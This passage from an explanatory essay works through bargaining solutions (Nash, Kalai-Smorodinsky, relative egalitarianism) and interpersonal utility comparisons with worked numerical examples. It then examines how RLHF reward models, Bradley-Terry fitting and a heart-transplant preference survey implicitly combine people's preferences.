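The result now depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose instead that last week's rota continues if the nurses can't agree, with Mara on evenings and Idris on nights. Plan B gives Mara no more than she would get without an agreement, so its product is 0, and plan A wins with 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Mara does better because she has less to lose if they fail to agree.

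This also rewards threats. If Lena and Omar divide $100, value money linearly and get nothing without an agreement, the product is highest at $50 each. If Lena can make Omar lose $60 whenever talks fail, at no cost to herself, the product becomes x(160 − x), where x is her share, and is highest when she gets $80. An AI system that serves both would need a disagreement point that neither can manipulate. There may also be no actual talks between them, in which case the outcome of failed talks can't define that point.

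A natural zero would make the disagreement point unnecessary. Louis Narens, a cognitive scientist, and Brian Skyrms, a philosopher, look for one in people's experiences. *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?* (Browning and Veit, 2021) explains their method, which treats the share of time spent in a state like a probability in a gamble. The zero is the intensity at which having an experience for a while is exactly as good as having no experience. Pleasant experiences have positive values and painful ones have negative values. Narens and Skyrms then multiply people's utilities, but this works only if all the experiences are pleasant or all are painful. For example, two people at −2 and −3 have the same product as two people at 2 and 3.

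### Nash's rule on the two tests

With a fixed disagreement point, removing options can't change how the Nash product ranks the rest. Nash's independence condition is slightly weaker, requiring only that the choice stay the same when other options are removed, provided the chosen option and the disagreement point remain available. Both conditions differ from Arrow's IIA, because the product can depend on preferences about a disagreement outcome that isn't on the menu.

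The protection disappears if the disagreement point moves with the menu. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara will eat at a restaurant drawn at random from those available if they can't agree. When only X and Y have tables, Ann's utilities are 1 and 0, and Ben's and Cara's are 0.9 and 1. No agreement would make all three better off than an even chance of X or Y, so they toss a coin. When the steakhouse, which all three score 0, gets a free table, Ben's and Cara's expected utility from a random draw falls from 0.95 to 0.63, while Ann's falls only from 0.5 to 0.33. The product of their gains over the random draw is now highest if they go to X for certain.

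Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, points out that more rules are possible when utility has a natural zero. If everyone's utility is positive and only its unit is arbitrary, some rules respect unanimity, avoid dictatorship and rank any two options using only people's utilities for those two. Under further technical conditions, all these rules raise each person's utility to a positive power and multiply the results. The powers act as weights, so counting everyone equally requires a separate condition, as it did after Harsanyi's theorem.

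Unbounded utility causes no problem for the product as long as the attainable gains are limited. Suppose Rosa's utility grows with every share of resources spent on forests, while Sam is nearly satisfied with a little. Both get 0 without an agreement, and a small decision would give Rosa and Sam either 1 and 0.4 or 0.5 and 0.5. The products are 0.4 and 0.25, so the first option, which Rosa prefers, wins. The choice is the same whether the system controls one share or 8 billion, whereas with a normalised sum Rosa would lose her influence as the system came to control more.

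Nash's theory requires the set of attainable utilities to be closed, bounded and convex. A closed set includes any point its members approach, so the theory doesn't cover the café that may close at any time before midnight. The set is convex when people can choose any lottery over the options.

If utilities are unbounded, the product of the stakeholders' gains may have no maximum. Suppose Freya's utility for k turbines is k, Hugo's is −√k, and they get four turbines if they can't agree. Any other fixed number is worse for one of them, but some gambles are better for both. With a 1% chance of 10,000 turbines and none otherwise, Freya's expected utility is 100 instead of 4, and Hugo's is −1 instead of −2, so the gains are 96 and 1. A 0.1% chance of a million turbines raises Freya's gain to 996 and leaves Hugo's at 1. A still smaller chance of even more turbines can always make the product larger.

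A cap on the number of turbines restores a maximum, and Nash's rule then works better than the normalised sum, which left Freya with no say over ordinary numbers of turbines as the cap rose. Under Nash's rule, as the cap rises, Hugo's gain from the best gamble stays close to 1, half of what he would gain from having no turbines at all, and Freya's gain keeps growing. But the best gamble depends on the cap. The chance of any turbines is 1.02% if the cap is 10,000 and about 0.1% if it is a million.

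### Equal fractions of the best attainable gain

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution for two people in 1975. They find each person's best attainable gain among the options that neither likes less than disagreement. They then choose the efficient option (one that can't be improved for one person without harming the other) that gives both people the same fraction of their best gain. Units cancel because the rule normalises each person's utilities, with disagreement at 0 and the best attainable option at 1. Unlike relative utilitarianism, it equalises these scores instead of adding them.

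Peitler and Schlag compare the rules in an example where each option is a number a between 0 and 1. One person's utility is 1 − a, the other's is a^0.4, and both get 0 if they don't agree. For instance, Nadia and Piet might be dividing a garden that neither can use without an agreement, with a as Piet's share. His utility rises steeply at first and then more slowly.

- The normalised sum is highest where a little more land adds as much to Piet's utility as it takes from Nadia's. That happens when 0.4a^(−0.6) = 1, which gives a ≈ 0.22.
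- Nash's product, (1 − a)a^0.4, is highest when 0.4(1 − a) = a, which gives a ≈ 0.29.
- Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution requires 1 − a = a^0.4, since each person's best gain is 1. This gives a ≈ 0.35.

If the two gains are the sides of a rectangle, maximising their sum gives the largest perimeter, Nash's rule gives the largest area, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives a square.

Suppose a local bylaw limits Piet to half of the garden. All three rules would have given him less than half without it, but the bylaw still changes the results of two of them.

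| Rule | Piet's share | Nadia's utility | Piet's utility | Piet's share under the bylaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalised sum | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Nash | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The bylaw lowers Piet's best attainable utility from 1 to 0.76. A normalised sum divides his utility by this smaller number, so each of his gains counts for more and he gets more land. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives him a fraction of his best gain, which has shrunk, so he gets less.

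Kalai and Smorodinsky accepted this dependence to satisfy a condition that Sprumont (2012), in *On relative egalitarianism*, calls Restricted Monotonicity. It requires that nobody end up worse off when new options leave everyone's highest and lowest attainable utilities unchanged. Nash's rule violates it. Suppose Nadia and Piet are choosing a greenhouse. Her favourite gives her a gain of 1 and him 0, his favourite gives her 0 and him 1, and a compromise gives each of them 0.75. Both rules choose the compromise. Then the shop offers a fourth greenhouse worth 1 to Nadia and 0.7 to Piet. Nash's rule selects it because the product of the two gains is 0.7, against 0.56 for the compromise, and Piet ends up worse off. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule chooses a lottery with a 77% chance of the new greenhouse and a 23% chance of Piet's favourite, which is worth 0.77 to each.

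Like range normalisation, the rule fails when gains are unbounded, because there is no best gain to take a fraction of. If Freya and Hugo cap the number of turbines, the rule picks the same gamble as Nash's rule, and that gamble changes with the cap.

### When a coin toss beats both outcomes

Neither solution can come from a social ranking that satisfies the expected-utility axioms. Peitler and Schlag, who call the result well known, give a short proof. Suppose Mara and Idris both want the only free week off, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other, and nobody gets it if they disagree. Both solutions choose a fair coin toss, which gives each nurse an expected utility of 0.5, over simply giving the week to either nurse. A ranking that produced this choice would have to put the toss strictly above both of the outcomes it mixes, which the axioms rule out.

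Giving Mara the week for certain is equivalent to a coin toss in which she gets it on both heads and tails. The fair toss differs only in giving Idris the week on tails. If the fair toss is better, the independence axiom implies that giving Idris the week is better than giving it to Mara. If the fair toss is also better than giving Idris the week for certain, the axiom implies the opposite. The argument applies to any bargaining rule that respects unanimity and gives people in symmetrical positions equal utility.

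Narens and Skyrms's product has the same problem. Suppose a fair coin toss gives two people utilities of either 4 and 1 or 1 and 4. Multiplying their expected utilities gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, but the product is 4 whichever way the coin lands. According to Browning and Veit, Narens and Skyrms accept that one must give up coherence or unanimity here, or go back to adding.

One can also reject the axiom. Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen argued in the 1960s and 1970s that tossing a coin is better than picking a winner because it gives everyone a chance. A system that adds utilities may toss a coin when the totals tie, but if Mara's claim were even slightly stronger, it would give her the week outright.

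Even after the coin lands on heads, the ranking that the fairness argument supports puts a new toss above giving Mara the week, so a system that kept re-evaluating would never stop tossing. Defenders of the argument can say that Mara's week is a different outcome once she has won it fairly. But if neither nurse cares how the clinic assigned the week, both are indifferent between the two outcomes, and by Pareto the system must be indifferent too, which brings back the contradiction. In that case, a system that values the toss for its own sake values something the stakeholders don't.

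Peitler and Schlag prefer the menu scale for bargaining because they want an arbitrator's choice to follow from a rational ranking. In bargaining, the menu contains only the options that everyone finds at least as good as disagreement. This also resolves the case where Bob lost his cookies because the system could have him whipped, provided that he wouldn't be whipped if there were no agreement. Whipping is then worse for him than disagreement, so it isn't on the menu, even if someone else would enjoy it. But if someone can make whipping the disagreement outcome, it is on the menu again and Bob loses his cookies as before.

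### Putting the lowest score first

Sprumont's *relative egalitarianism* uses the 0-to-1 scores of relative utilitarianism but ranks options by their lowest score instead of adding the scores. It breaks ties by the second lowest score, and so on. For the clinic's weekends, the agency staff option scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, while the other two options each give somebody a 0, so agency staff rank first. A lottery with a 29% chance of volunteers and a 71% chance of agency staff ranks higher still, because it raises the lowest score to 0.64.

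Relative egalitarianism gives up the independence axiom for the social ranking, though individuals still satisfy all the expected-utility axioms. In return, it satisfies a condition from Sprumont called Preference for Compromise, which relative utilitarianism violates. Suppose everyone has a strict preference between a and b, people disagree about which is better, and each person finds c better than their less preferred option but no better than their preferred one. Society must then rank c at least as high as at least one of a and b. Together with Pareto, anonymity and two further conditions, Preference for Compromise singles out relative egalitarianism.

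Sprumont acknowledges that the condition covers very poor compromises. If a gives two people scores of 1 and 0, b gives them 0 and 1, and c gives them 0.01 each, his rule ranks c above both a and b. A coin toss between a and b would be far better than c, but this helps only if the system is allowed to choose at random. Under the rule, raising one person's score from 0.1 to 0.11 would also justify lowering everyone else's from 0.9 to 0.2, even in a large group.

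The ranking also depends on which options are available. Without the steakhouse, X leaves both Ben and Cara at 0 and Y leaves only Ann at 0, so Y wins. With the steakhouse, the lowest score for X is 0.9 and X wins. Sprumont defends some changes of this kind. He argues that if two people have opposite preferences between a and b, society should be indifferent. If c then becomes available, and one person ranks a above b above c while the other ranks c above b above a, b has become a compromise and should now beat a. He requires the ranking to stay the same only when each person finds the new option no better than their best existing option and no worse than their worst. His main reason is practical convenience, and he calls the restriction "somewhat ad hoc".

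Sprumont's menus start from finitely many options, so everyone has a best and a worst option. If Freya and Hugo cut off their scales at N turbines, her score for k turbines is k/N and his is 1 − √(k/N). Without lotteries, the lower of the two scores is highest at about 0.38N, where they are equal. This is a compromise, whereas the normalised sum picks either none or N. But the result still depends on the cut-off, since it is 38 turbines if N is 100 and about 3,800 if N is 10,000.

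### Counting votes

A rule that uses only rankings works without a common unit of utility or a limit on how large utilities can get. Suppose Freya and Hugo have a third co-owner, Ines, who wants six turbines and likes other numbers less the further they are from six. In a majority vote between six and any smaller number, Ines and Freya vote for six. Against any larger number, Ines and Hugo do. It doesn't matter that Freya's utility grows faster than Hugo's falls, or whether the list of options stops at ten turbines or a million.

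Freya and Hugo cancel each other out in every vote, so Ines decides everything, even if she hardly cares. In Pearce's kindergarten, the fifth child would be outvoted four to one and die. The owners' votes don't form a cycle, but Arrow's theorem shows that no rule based on rankings alone can meet all of the theorem's conditions in general.

A points system such as the Borda count needs more restrictions on people's preferences than a majority vote does. If there is no limit on the number of turbines, Hugo would give every number infinitely many points, because he ranks infinitely many others below it. Baccelli notes that with infinitely many options, the Borda count requires everyone to sort them into finitely many groups of equally good options, and relative utilitarianism requires everyone to have a best and a worst option. He considers both restrictions fairly innocuous because people can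 still differ in many ways. But they exclude Freya, whose preferences are the source of the problem.

Baccelli also doubts that rules like these avoid comparing people. The Borda count treats having five options below one's choice as the same for everyone. Relative utilitarianism compares how far people move along their own range, and relative egalitarianism compares how high they stand on it. These comparisons don't require welfare itself to be comparable, and on Baccelli's account, dropping Arrow's independence condition allows them. Arrow wrote in 1967 that irrelevant alternatives might be useful for interpersonal comparisons.

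### Comparing people directly

If a rule still depends on comparing people's well-being, the system could look for evidence of how well off they are. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, starts with easy cases. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his family are in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any account of well-being. Other comparisons depend on which account is used. A slave who feels content may be happier than a self-pitying millionaire but worse off by most other measures.

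Pivato adds that people already compare different minds when they make decisions about their own lives. Someone who saves for retirement judges that an older self, with different tastes, will get more from the money. Someone considering psychotherapy has to compare the person they are with the person they might become. If people can make such comparisons across decades, he argues, they can probably make them for at least some other people. Extending this to strangers is a larger step, because we don't remember their pasts as we do our own.

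Such judgements needn't be precise. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer without an exact exchange rate between his welfare and theirs. In Sen's model of *partial comparability*, each person's weight can take any value within some range, and one option ranks above another only if its weighted sum is higher for every permitted combination of weights. This ranks more pairs of options than unanimity does, but can leave some pairs unranked.

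For the nurses, plan B has the higher total unless Mara's gap between night and day matters more than 3.5 times as much as Idris's. If the clinic is confident that Mara's gap matters between half and twice as much as Idris's, plan B ranks higher. If it is confident only that her gap matters between one and five times as much, the plans remain unranked.

The weights come from evidence about people, so a new restaurant or a paid day off doesn't alter them. As long as the evidence stays the same, the ranking satisfies both IIA and menu independence. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the ranking uses interpersonal comparisons of utility, which Arrow excluded. When those comparisons are imprecise, the ranking is incomplete.

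Gaps in the ranking can leave everyone worse off when the system makes decisions in sequence. Suppose the clinic starts with plan A plus a free lunch for both nurses, and plan B is unranked against plan A with or without the lunch. The system may switch to plan B and later to plan A without the lunch. Each switch is permissible, but both nurses would rather have kept the lunch. The system can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up, but then its choice depends on which options it gave up earlier.

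Partial comparison doesn't solve the problem of unbounded utility. Suppose one unit of Freya's utility counts for somewhere between a tenth of one of Hugo's units and a whole one. Any number of turbines above 100 then ranks above none, and numbers between one and 100 are unranked against none. Widening the range raises the number of turbines needed for Freya's preference to prevail, but some number is always enough. If the system compared how people feel instead of what they prefer, there might be a limit, since a brain can probably feel only so much satisfaction about turbines. But the system would then ignore part of what Freya wants.

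Sceptics think there are no facts about how people's utilities compare for the evidence to reveal. Robbins thought that such comparisons rest on ethics, not science, but still gave them an important role in economics. Narens and Skyrms go further and deny that there is any truth about how one person's pleasure compares with another's, beyond the conventions people adopt. Browning and Veit find this hard to believe, because people share much of their anatomy and evolutionary history, which could ground facts about how intense their experiences are. They admit that similarity is a weaker guide where people do differ, and that science may not find a common measure. Biology would also be more useful for comparing pleasures than for comparing preferences about things a person never experiences, such as the number of stars in the Milky Way.

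Narens and Skyrms would let people settle the exchange rate between their utilities through discussion. Once people agree on a rate, the system can add utilities again, using units that have a moral status instead of a factual one. But these discussions can end in more than one stable agreement, and which one people reach depends on how much goodwill they have and how willing they are to exploit one another.

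## How present AI systems combine people's preferences

Narens and Skyrms propose that people settle the exchange rate between their utilities by talking to one another. When developers train a language model on people's preferences, the rate usually follows from a statistical formula instead. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people pick the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. The developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives every possible answer a score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

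### Measuring utility by consistency

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats every choice as partly random. If a person's utilities for answers x and y are r(x) and r(y), the model gives the probability that they pick x as

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Suppose Ann and Ben compare the same two answers many times. Ann picks x 88% of the time, so her utility gap is ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 in favour of x. Ben picks y 60% of the time, so his gap is 0.41 in favour of y. Adding the gaps favours x by about 1.6. Range normalisation on the pair rescales each person's gap to 1, so x and y tie.

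Bradley-Terry utilities have a unit. A gap of 1 means that any person picks the higher-utility answer 73% of the time. Adding a third answer to the menu doesn't change the gap between the first two, so a sum of separately fitted Bradley-Terry utilities satisfies both IIA and menu independence.

But the unit measures how consistently people choose, much like the just-noticeable differences Edgeworth wanted to count. Ann may pick x reliably because it is a little shorter, while Ben hesitates because the choice matters a great deal to him and both answers have serious faults. If Ann gets bored and picks at random in a quarter of the comparisons, her share for x falls to 78.5% and her gap to 1.30, so she loses a third of her influence even though her preferences haven't changed.

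The problem is worse if Ann picks x every time. A developer fits the model by finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. This means minimising the sum of ln(1 + e^(−g)) over all comparisons, where g is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the other. If Ann always picks x, a larger gap always reduces this sum, so her utility has no finite value even though there are only two options.

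A penalty on large gaps solves this, but the size of the penalty then determines Ann's influence. Her gap is 3.4 if the developer adds a penalty of 0.005g² per comparison, and 5.2 if the penalty is a tenth as large. If four other people each pick y 75% of the time, their gaps add up to 4.2 under the larger penalty, which outweighs Ann's gap, but only 4.4 under the smaller one, which is less than hers.

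### One reward model for everyone

Developers who use RLHF typically pool everyone's choices and fit a single model rather than one for each person, treating disagreement as noise around a shared judgement (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). If Ann and Ben contribute the same number of comparisons, x wins 64% of them and the pooled gap is ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.58, whereas the average of their separate gaps is 0.79.

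Pooling shrinks strong preferences because nobody can pick an answer more than 100% of the time, and this can change which answer scores higher. Suppose Ann picks x over y 99% of the time, while Ben and Cara each pick y 80% of the time. Ann's gap is 4.60 in favour of x and the other two each have a gap of 1.39 in favour of y, so x's total is higher by 1.82. But x wins only 46% of the pooled comparisons, so the pooled model scores y higher.

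With more than two answers, pooling gives the same ranking as the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed for RLHF in 2024. Suppose we have unlimited comparisons and can give every answer any score. At the best fit, the share of comparisons that the model predicts an answer will win against randomly drawn opponents equals the share it actually wins. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to a paper on tournaments that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the model ranks answers by how often they beat a random opponent, which is their Borda score.

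The random opponents are the answers that somebody sampled for comparison. These answers form the reference set, and each counts in proportion to how often it appears. In the first Borda example, two of the seven stakeholders rank x above y above z, two rank z above x above y, and three rank y above z above x. If the three answers appear equally often, y gets the highest score, but it leads x only because more stakeholders prefer y to z than prefer x to z. If z makes up less than a seventh of the sampled answers, x overtakes y, although no stakeholder has changed their mind. Near-copies of an answer shift the scores in the same way as duplicate recipes did for Lena and Omar.

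Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they fit the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, so each answer wins one contest and all three tie.

The next stage of training can make the model give the higher-scoring answer almost every time, even when its lead is small. RLHF multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β controls how strongly the scores change the model. Suppose the original model gives x and y equally often, and x scores 0.58 higher than y, as it does when Ann's and Ben's choices are pooled. If β is 1, the trained model gives x 64% of the time, which matches their pooled choices. If β is 10, it gives x 99.7% of the time,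 and Ben almost never sees the answer he prefers.

### The cost of missing information

When each person answers only once, it is impossible to tell from the pooled choices whose preferences are strong. Ann had a 99% chance of choosing x and the other two each had a 20% chance, so x won 46% of the comparisons, yet it had the higher total utility. If all three had a 46% chance of choosing x, the data would look the same, but y would have the higher total utility. Halpern and colleagues note that such cases arise whenever the probability of a choice is not a linear function of the utility gap.

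Researchers measure the possible loss by *distortion*, which is the highest average utility that any answer could give people divided by the average utility that a method's choice gives them, in the worst case consistent with the data. Halpern and colleagues report 2025 results by Gölz and colleagues, which assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with every gap in utility multiplied by a number η. The larger η is, the more reliably people pick what they prefer. If η is 10, a person picks the better answer 73% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 99.3% of the time when it is 0.5.

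For large η, the worst-case distortion of a pooled reward model is at least about η and at most of the order of η². With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee distortion below about η/2. *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound without using scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. For the seven stakeholders, the mix is x with probability 3/7, y with probability 3/7 and z with probability 1/7, however often z appears in the sample. The method still violates menu independence, because it always chooses x if z is unavailable.

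These results assume that people's utilities share a common scale. They compare each method with the highest total utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and they assume that η is the same for everybody. If Ann chooses more carefully than Ben, their choices can be equally consistent even when their utility gaps differ. A method with low distortion comes close to maximising a particular sum, which may not be the right one to maximise.

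Asking each person more questions would help. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between x and y, while in another, half the people firmly prefer x and half firmly prefer y. One question per person yields an even split in both. If everyone answers the same question twice, people with firm preferences always repeat their answers, while indifferent people do so only half the time. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences. They also mention asking people to pick the best of three answers and recording how long they take to choose.

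### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda result holds only if each answer's score can be set independently. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the answers, so changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model whose score is a weighted sum of features can rank answer y above answer x even though every annotator prefers x. This violates the Pareto condition, the least controversial of Harsanyi's premises.

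Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single voter. In our numerical version of their example, each answer has two features, and the voter's utility is half the value of the first plus the value of the second.

| Answer | Features | Voter's utility | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
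| c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | −0.01 |

Suppose the model's weight vector must have length 1. Features differ much more in the comparisons involving a than in the comparison between b and c, so the comparisons involving a dominate the fit. The best weights are about (1, 0.004), which rank c below b even though the only voter prefers c. Disagreement among several voters can limit the weights similarly, even without an explicit cap. A sum of the voters' utilities with positive weights would never rank c below b if every voter preferred c.

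A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably limited parameters. Better data may help more, since a weighted sum of features does respect unanimity, under some further assumptions, if the differences between compared answers are spread evenly over all directions and are all the same size. Even then, the weighted sum can contradict a consistent ranking that a majority supports on every pair.

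Unanimity may be a weak test when the voters are many raters, because they will seldom all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore treat principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. With two or three principles, one answer will quite often be better on all of them, and a reward model that prefers the other answer is wrong however the principles are weighted.

### Separate models and a new scale

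Developers can fit a separate reward model to each person or group. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group annotators by demographics or by the pattern of their choices. The system can then show several answers, pick the model that best matches the user, or draw a model at random for each reply. None of these requires adding utilities. But a hospital can't give each stakeholder their own way of allocating kidneys, so some systems still have to combine the models.

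In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) take a weighted sum of individual Bradley-Terry utilities. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of features from a fixed list, and their welfare is the average utility they gain compared with a system that decides at random. People who choose more consistently have larger feature weights and so more influence on the total.

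If people know this, they can gain by reporting larger weights than they have. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider rules that prevent this. One rule ignores the size of people's preferences and takes a vote on each decision the system will face. With a simple majority vote, this is the same as range normalisation on a menu of two options. Another rule is the random dictator, and a single model can reproduce its average effect.

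A developer might also divide each separate model's scores by their standard deviation over the sampled answers before adding them, which is called variance normalisation. Suppose one group's model scores x at 2 and y at 0, and another's scores x at 0 and y at 1. How the totals for x and y compare then depends on whether the sample contains a third answer, z, and on which group dislikes it.

| Sampled answers | Stake of the group that prefers x | Stake of the group that prefers y | Winner |
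| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x and y | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| x, y and z, with z at 0 and −5 | 2.12 | 0.38 | x |
| x, y and z, with z at −5 and 0 | 0.68 | 2.12 | y |

The sample here has the same role as the restaurant menu. If the developer draws a new sample for every question, the two groups' relative weights change each time. A fixed collection of test answers would keep the weights constant, but somebody would have to choose it.

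### A survey on heart transplants

A fixed list of features avoids sampling altogether. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* follows this approach from the survey questions through to a finished policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States. Instead of asking which patient should get a heart, the researchers asked what the whole system should achieve. Every question compared two hypothetical outcomes on six measures:

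- life years gained per donated heart
- one-year survival among patients who don't get a transplant
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance that hearts travel

In one question, the second option offered 10.4 life years per heart instead of 9.7, and much better survival on the waiting list. But its transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities was 57.2% instead of 62.6%. Participants could also answer that the options were too close to call. An algorithm used each answer to narrow down the person's weights for the six measures and to choose the next question.

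Twenty-six members of academic communities, 14 of them with doctorates, finished the survey. They needed between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of about 40. Another 22 people gave up, after about eight questions on average. The fitted weights predicted 76% of participants' answers to ten further questions, or 80% excluding those too close to call. For the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices in writing, the weights predicted 82% of the answers, compared with 79% for the best of several methods that gave the explanations to a language model.

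Life years received an average weight of 0.37, survival on the waiting list 0.28, and every other measure 0.12 or less. The researchers trained a policy to maximise the group's utility and simulated it on records from April to December 2019. They compared it with the current American rules, with a simple policy that always picks the patient who would gain the most life years, and with the best allocation possible with perfect foresight.

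| | Current rules | Most life years | New policy | Perfect foresight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The percentages depend on where we set the zero of the utility scale. If we add 0.5 to every utility, no preference changes, but the current rules rise from 66% to 84% of the best possible. Comparing differences in utility avoids this problem. The new policy closes 84% of the gap between the current rules and perfect foresight, and the simple policy, which uses nothing from the survey, closes 77%.

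The group's utility also depends on how the researchers scaled each person's weights before averaging them. The study's appendix averages weight vectors of length 1, while its table of results lists weights that sum to 1. The two versions can rank options differently. For example, if two stakeholders' weights for two measures are (3, 4) and (1, 0), an option that scores (0.4, 0) loses to one that scores (0, 0.88) when each person's weights are scaled to length 1, but beats it when they are scaled to sum to 1.

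| Scaling | Stakeholders' weights | Average | Value of (0.4, 0) | Value of (0, 0.88) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length 1 | (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Sum 1 | (0.43, 0.57) and (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.29) | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Every measure runs from 0 to 1 and more is always better, so a person's worst conceivable outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility equal to the sum of their weights. Making the weights sum to 1 is therefore range normalisation over all combinations of the six measures. Making the vector's length 1 is variance normalisation, if we treat the measures as independent and equally spread out. Setting the length to 1 favours people with many concerns. The weights of someone who cares equally about all six measures add up to 2.45, compared with 1 for someone who cares about only one.

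The choice probably made little difference to the comparison between the new policy and the current rules, since the new policy does better on every measure except distance. It could matter more when comparing the new policy with the simple one. The simple policy gains slightly more life years per heart and gives more patients a transplant within a year, but it does worse for both groups of disadvantaged patients.

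### Limits that hide large utilities

All six measures in the heart study stop at 1, so no participant can have an unbounded utility. But somebody had to decide how many life years count as 1, just as somebody had to pick N for Freya and Hugo's turbines. If the weights are right, a participant's utility keeps rising beyond that number of years. The limit comes from the choice of scale, and the participants never said that further life years would be worth nothing to them.

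In the framework of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a system's effect on people's welfare depends on a vector they call its *impact*. The length of this vector can't exceed half the average length of the feature differences between the options. This limits the system's influence on each feature, but not the weights people place on the features. If Ann always picks the answer with more of some feature, her fitted weight for it grows without limit, and any nonzero impact on that feature can outweigh everything Ben wants.

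Another way to keep rewards finite is to clip them, which means replacing every score above some limit with the limit itself. In the case of Freya and her business partner, a cap on their utilities led the system to reject a gamble that both of them wanted. Such errors are hard to notice in pairwise choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone with a utility gap of 20 between two options picks the worse one about once in 485 million comparisons. No survey could show whether Freya's utility gap between no turbines and a million turbines is 20 or a million, because she would give the same answers either way. The reward model's figure for that gap must therefore come from the clipping limit, the penalty on large scores, or extrapolation from smaller wind farms.

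Asking Freya to choose between gambles would show whether her utility is bounded. If it is unbounded, she will give up a guaranteed thousand turbines for any chance of more, however small, as long as the number on offer is large enough. RLHF usually asks people to compare particular answers, not gambles over answers, so it usually doesn't test this. Bounded features and clipped rewards keep the sum finite by replacing Freya's utility function with a different one that fits the same data.

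### Are preferences the right input?

Some critics think no choice of scale would fix these systems, because utilities are the wrong thing to add. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, often in response to their circumstances. Someone who has to choose between a career and caring for a parent may find that neither option is better, but that they aren't equally good either. A utility function can't represent this, because it has to give each option a number.

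They also argue that surveys mix up different kinds of preference. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers may show how much people would enjoy the stories, but not whether the model should write them. When annotators judge whether an answer is harmful, they aren't reporting their own welfare. And if most of them don't recognise certain forms of discrimination, a model trained on their pooled judgements will also fail to recognise them.

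This objection also affects how we should interpret the Bradley-Terry unit. If Ann and Ben are both judging whether an answer is toxic, it may be reasonable to give more weight to the one who judges more consistently, as we would with a more precise instrument. But if they are saying what they want for themselves, being more consistent doesn't give Ann a stronger claim than Ben. A pooled data set often contains both kinds of choice, and the formula treats them alike.

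Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on these standards. They suggest, for instance, that copyright holders could have a veto, or that developers could ask the people most exposed to a harm to judge it.

A defender of aggregation can reply that people also disagree about standards. A veto is itself a rule for combining claims, and so is a decision to consult only those most at risk. Halpern and colleagues make a related point about *constitutional AI*, in which developers train a model on a written list of principles. Whoever writes the list has to combine different people's views, and somebody has to use discretion when the principles conflict. If a system scores answers for helpfulness and harmlessness and adds the scores, it needs a common scale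 for the two, just as the clinic needed one for Mara and Idris.

The defender can also use Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' distinction between a procedure for making decisions and the standard that makes a decision right. On their view, the preferences that people report are information about what matters, and different procedures suit different purposes. A normalised sum could be one of those procedures. But a defender who accepts this can no longer justify the sum by saying that it measures how well off people are. They must argue instead that the sum is fair or that the stakeholders have agreed to use it, and in RLHF the annotators have usually not agreed to this.
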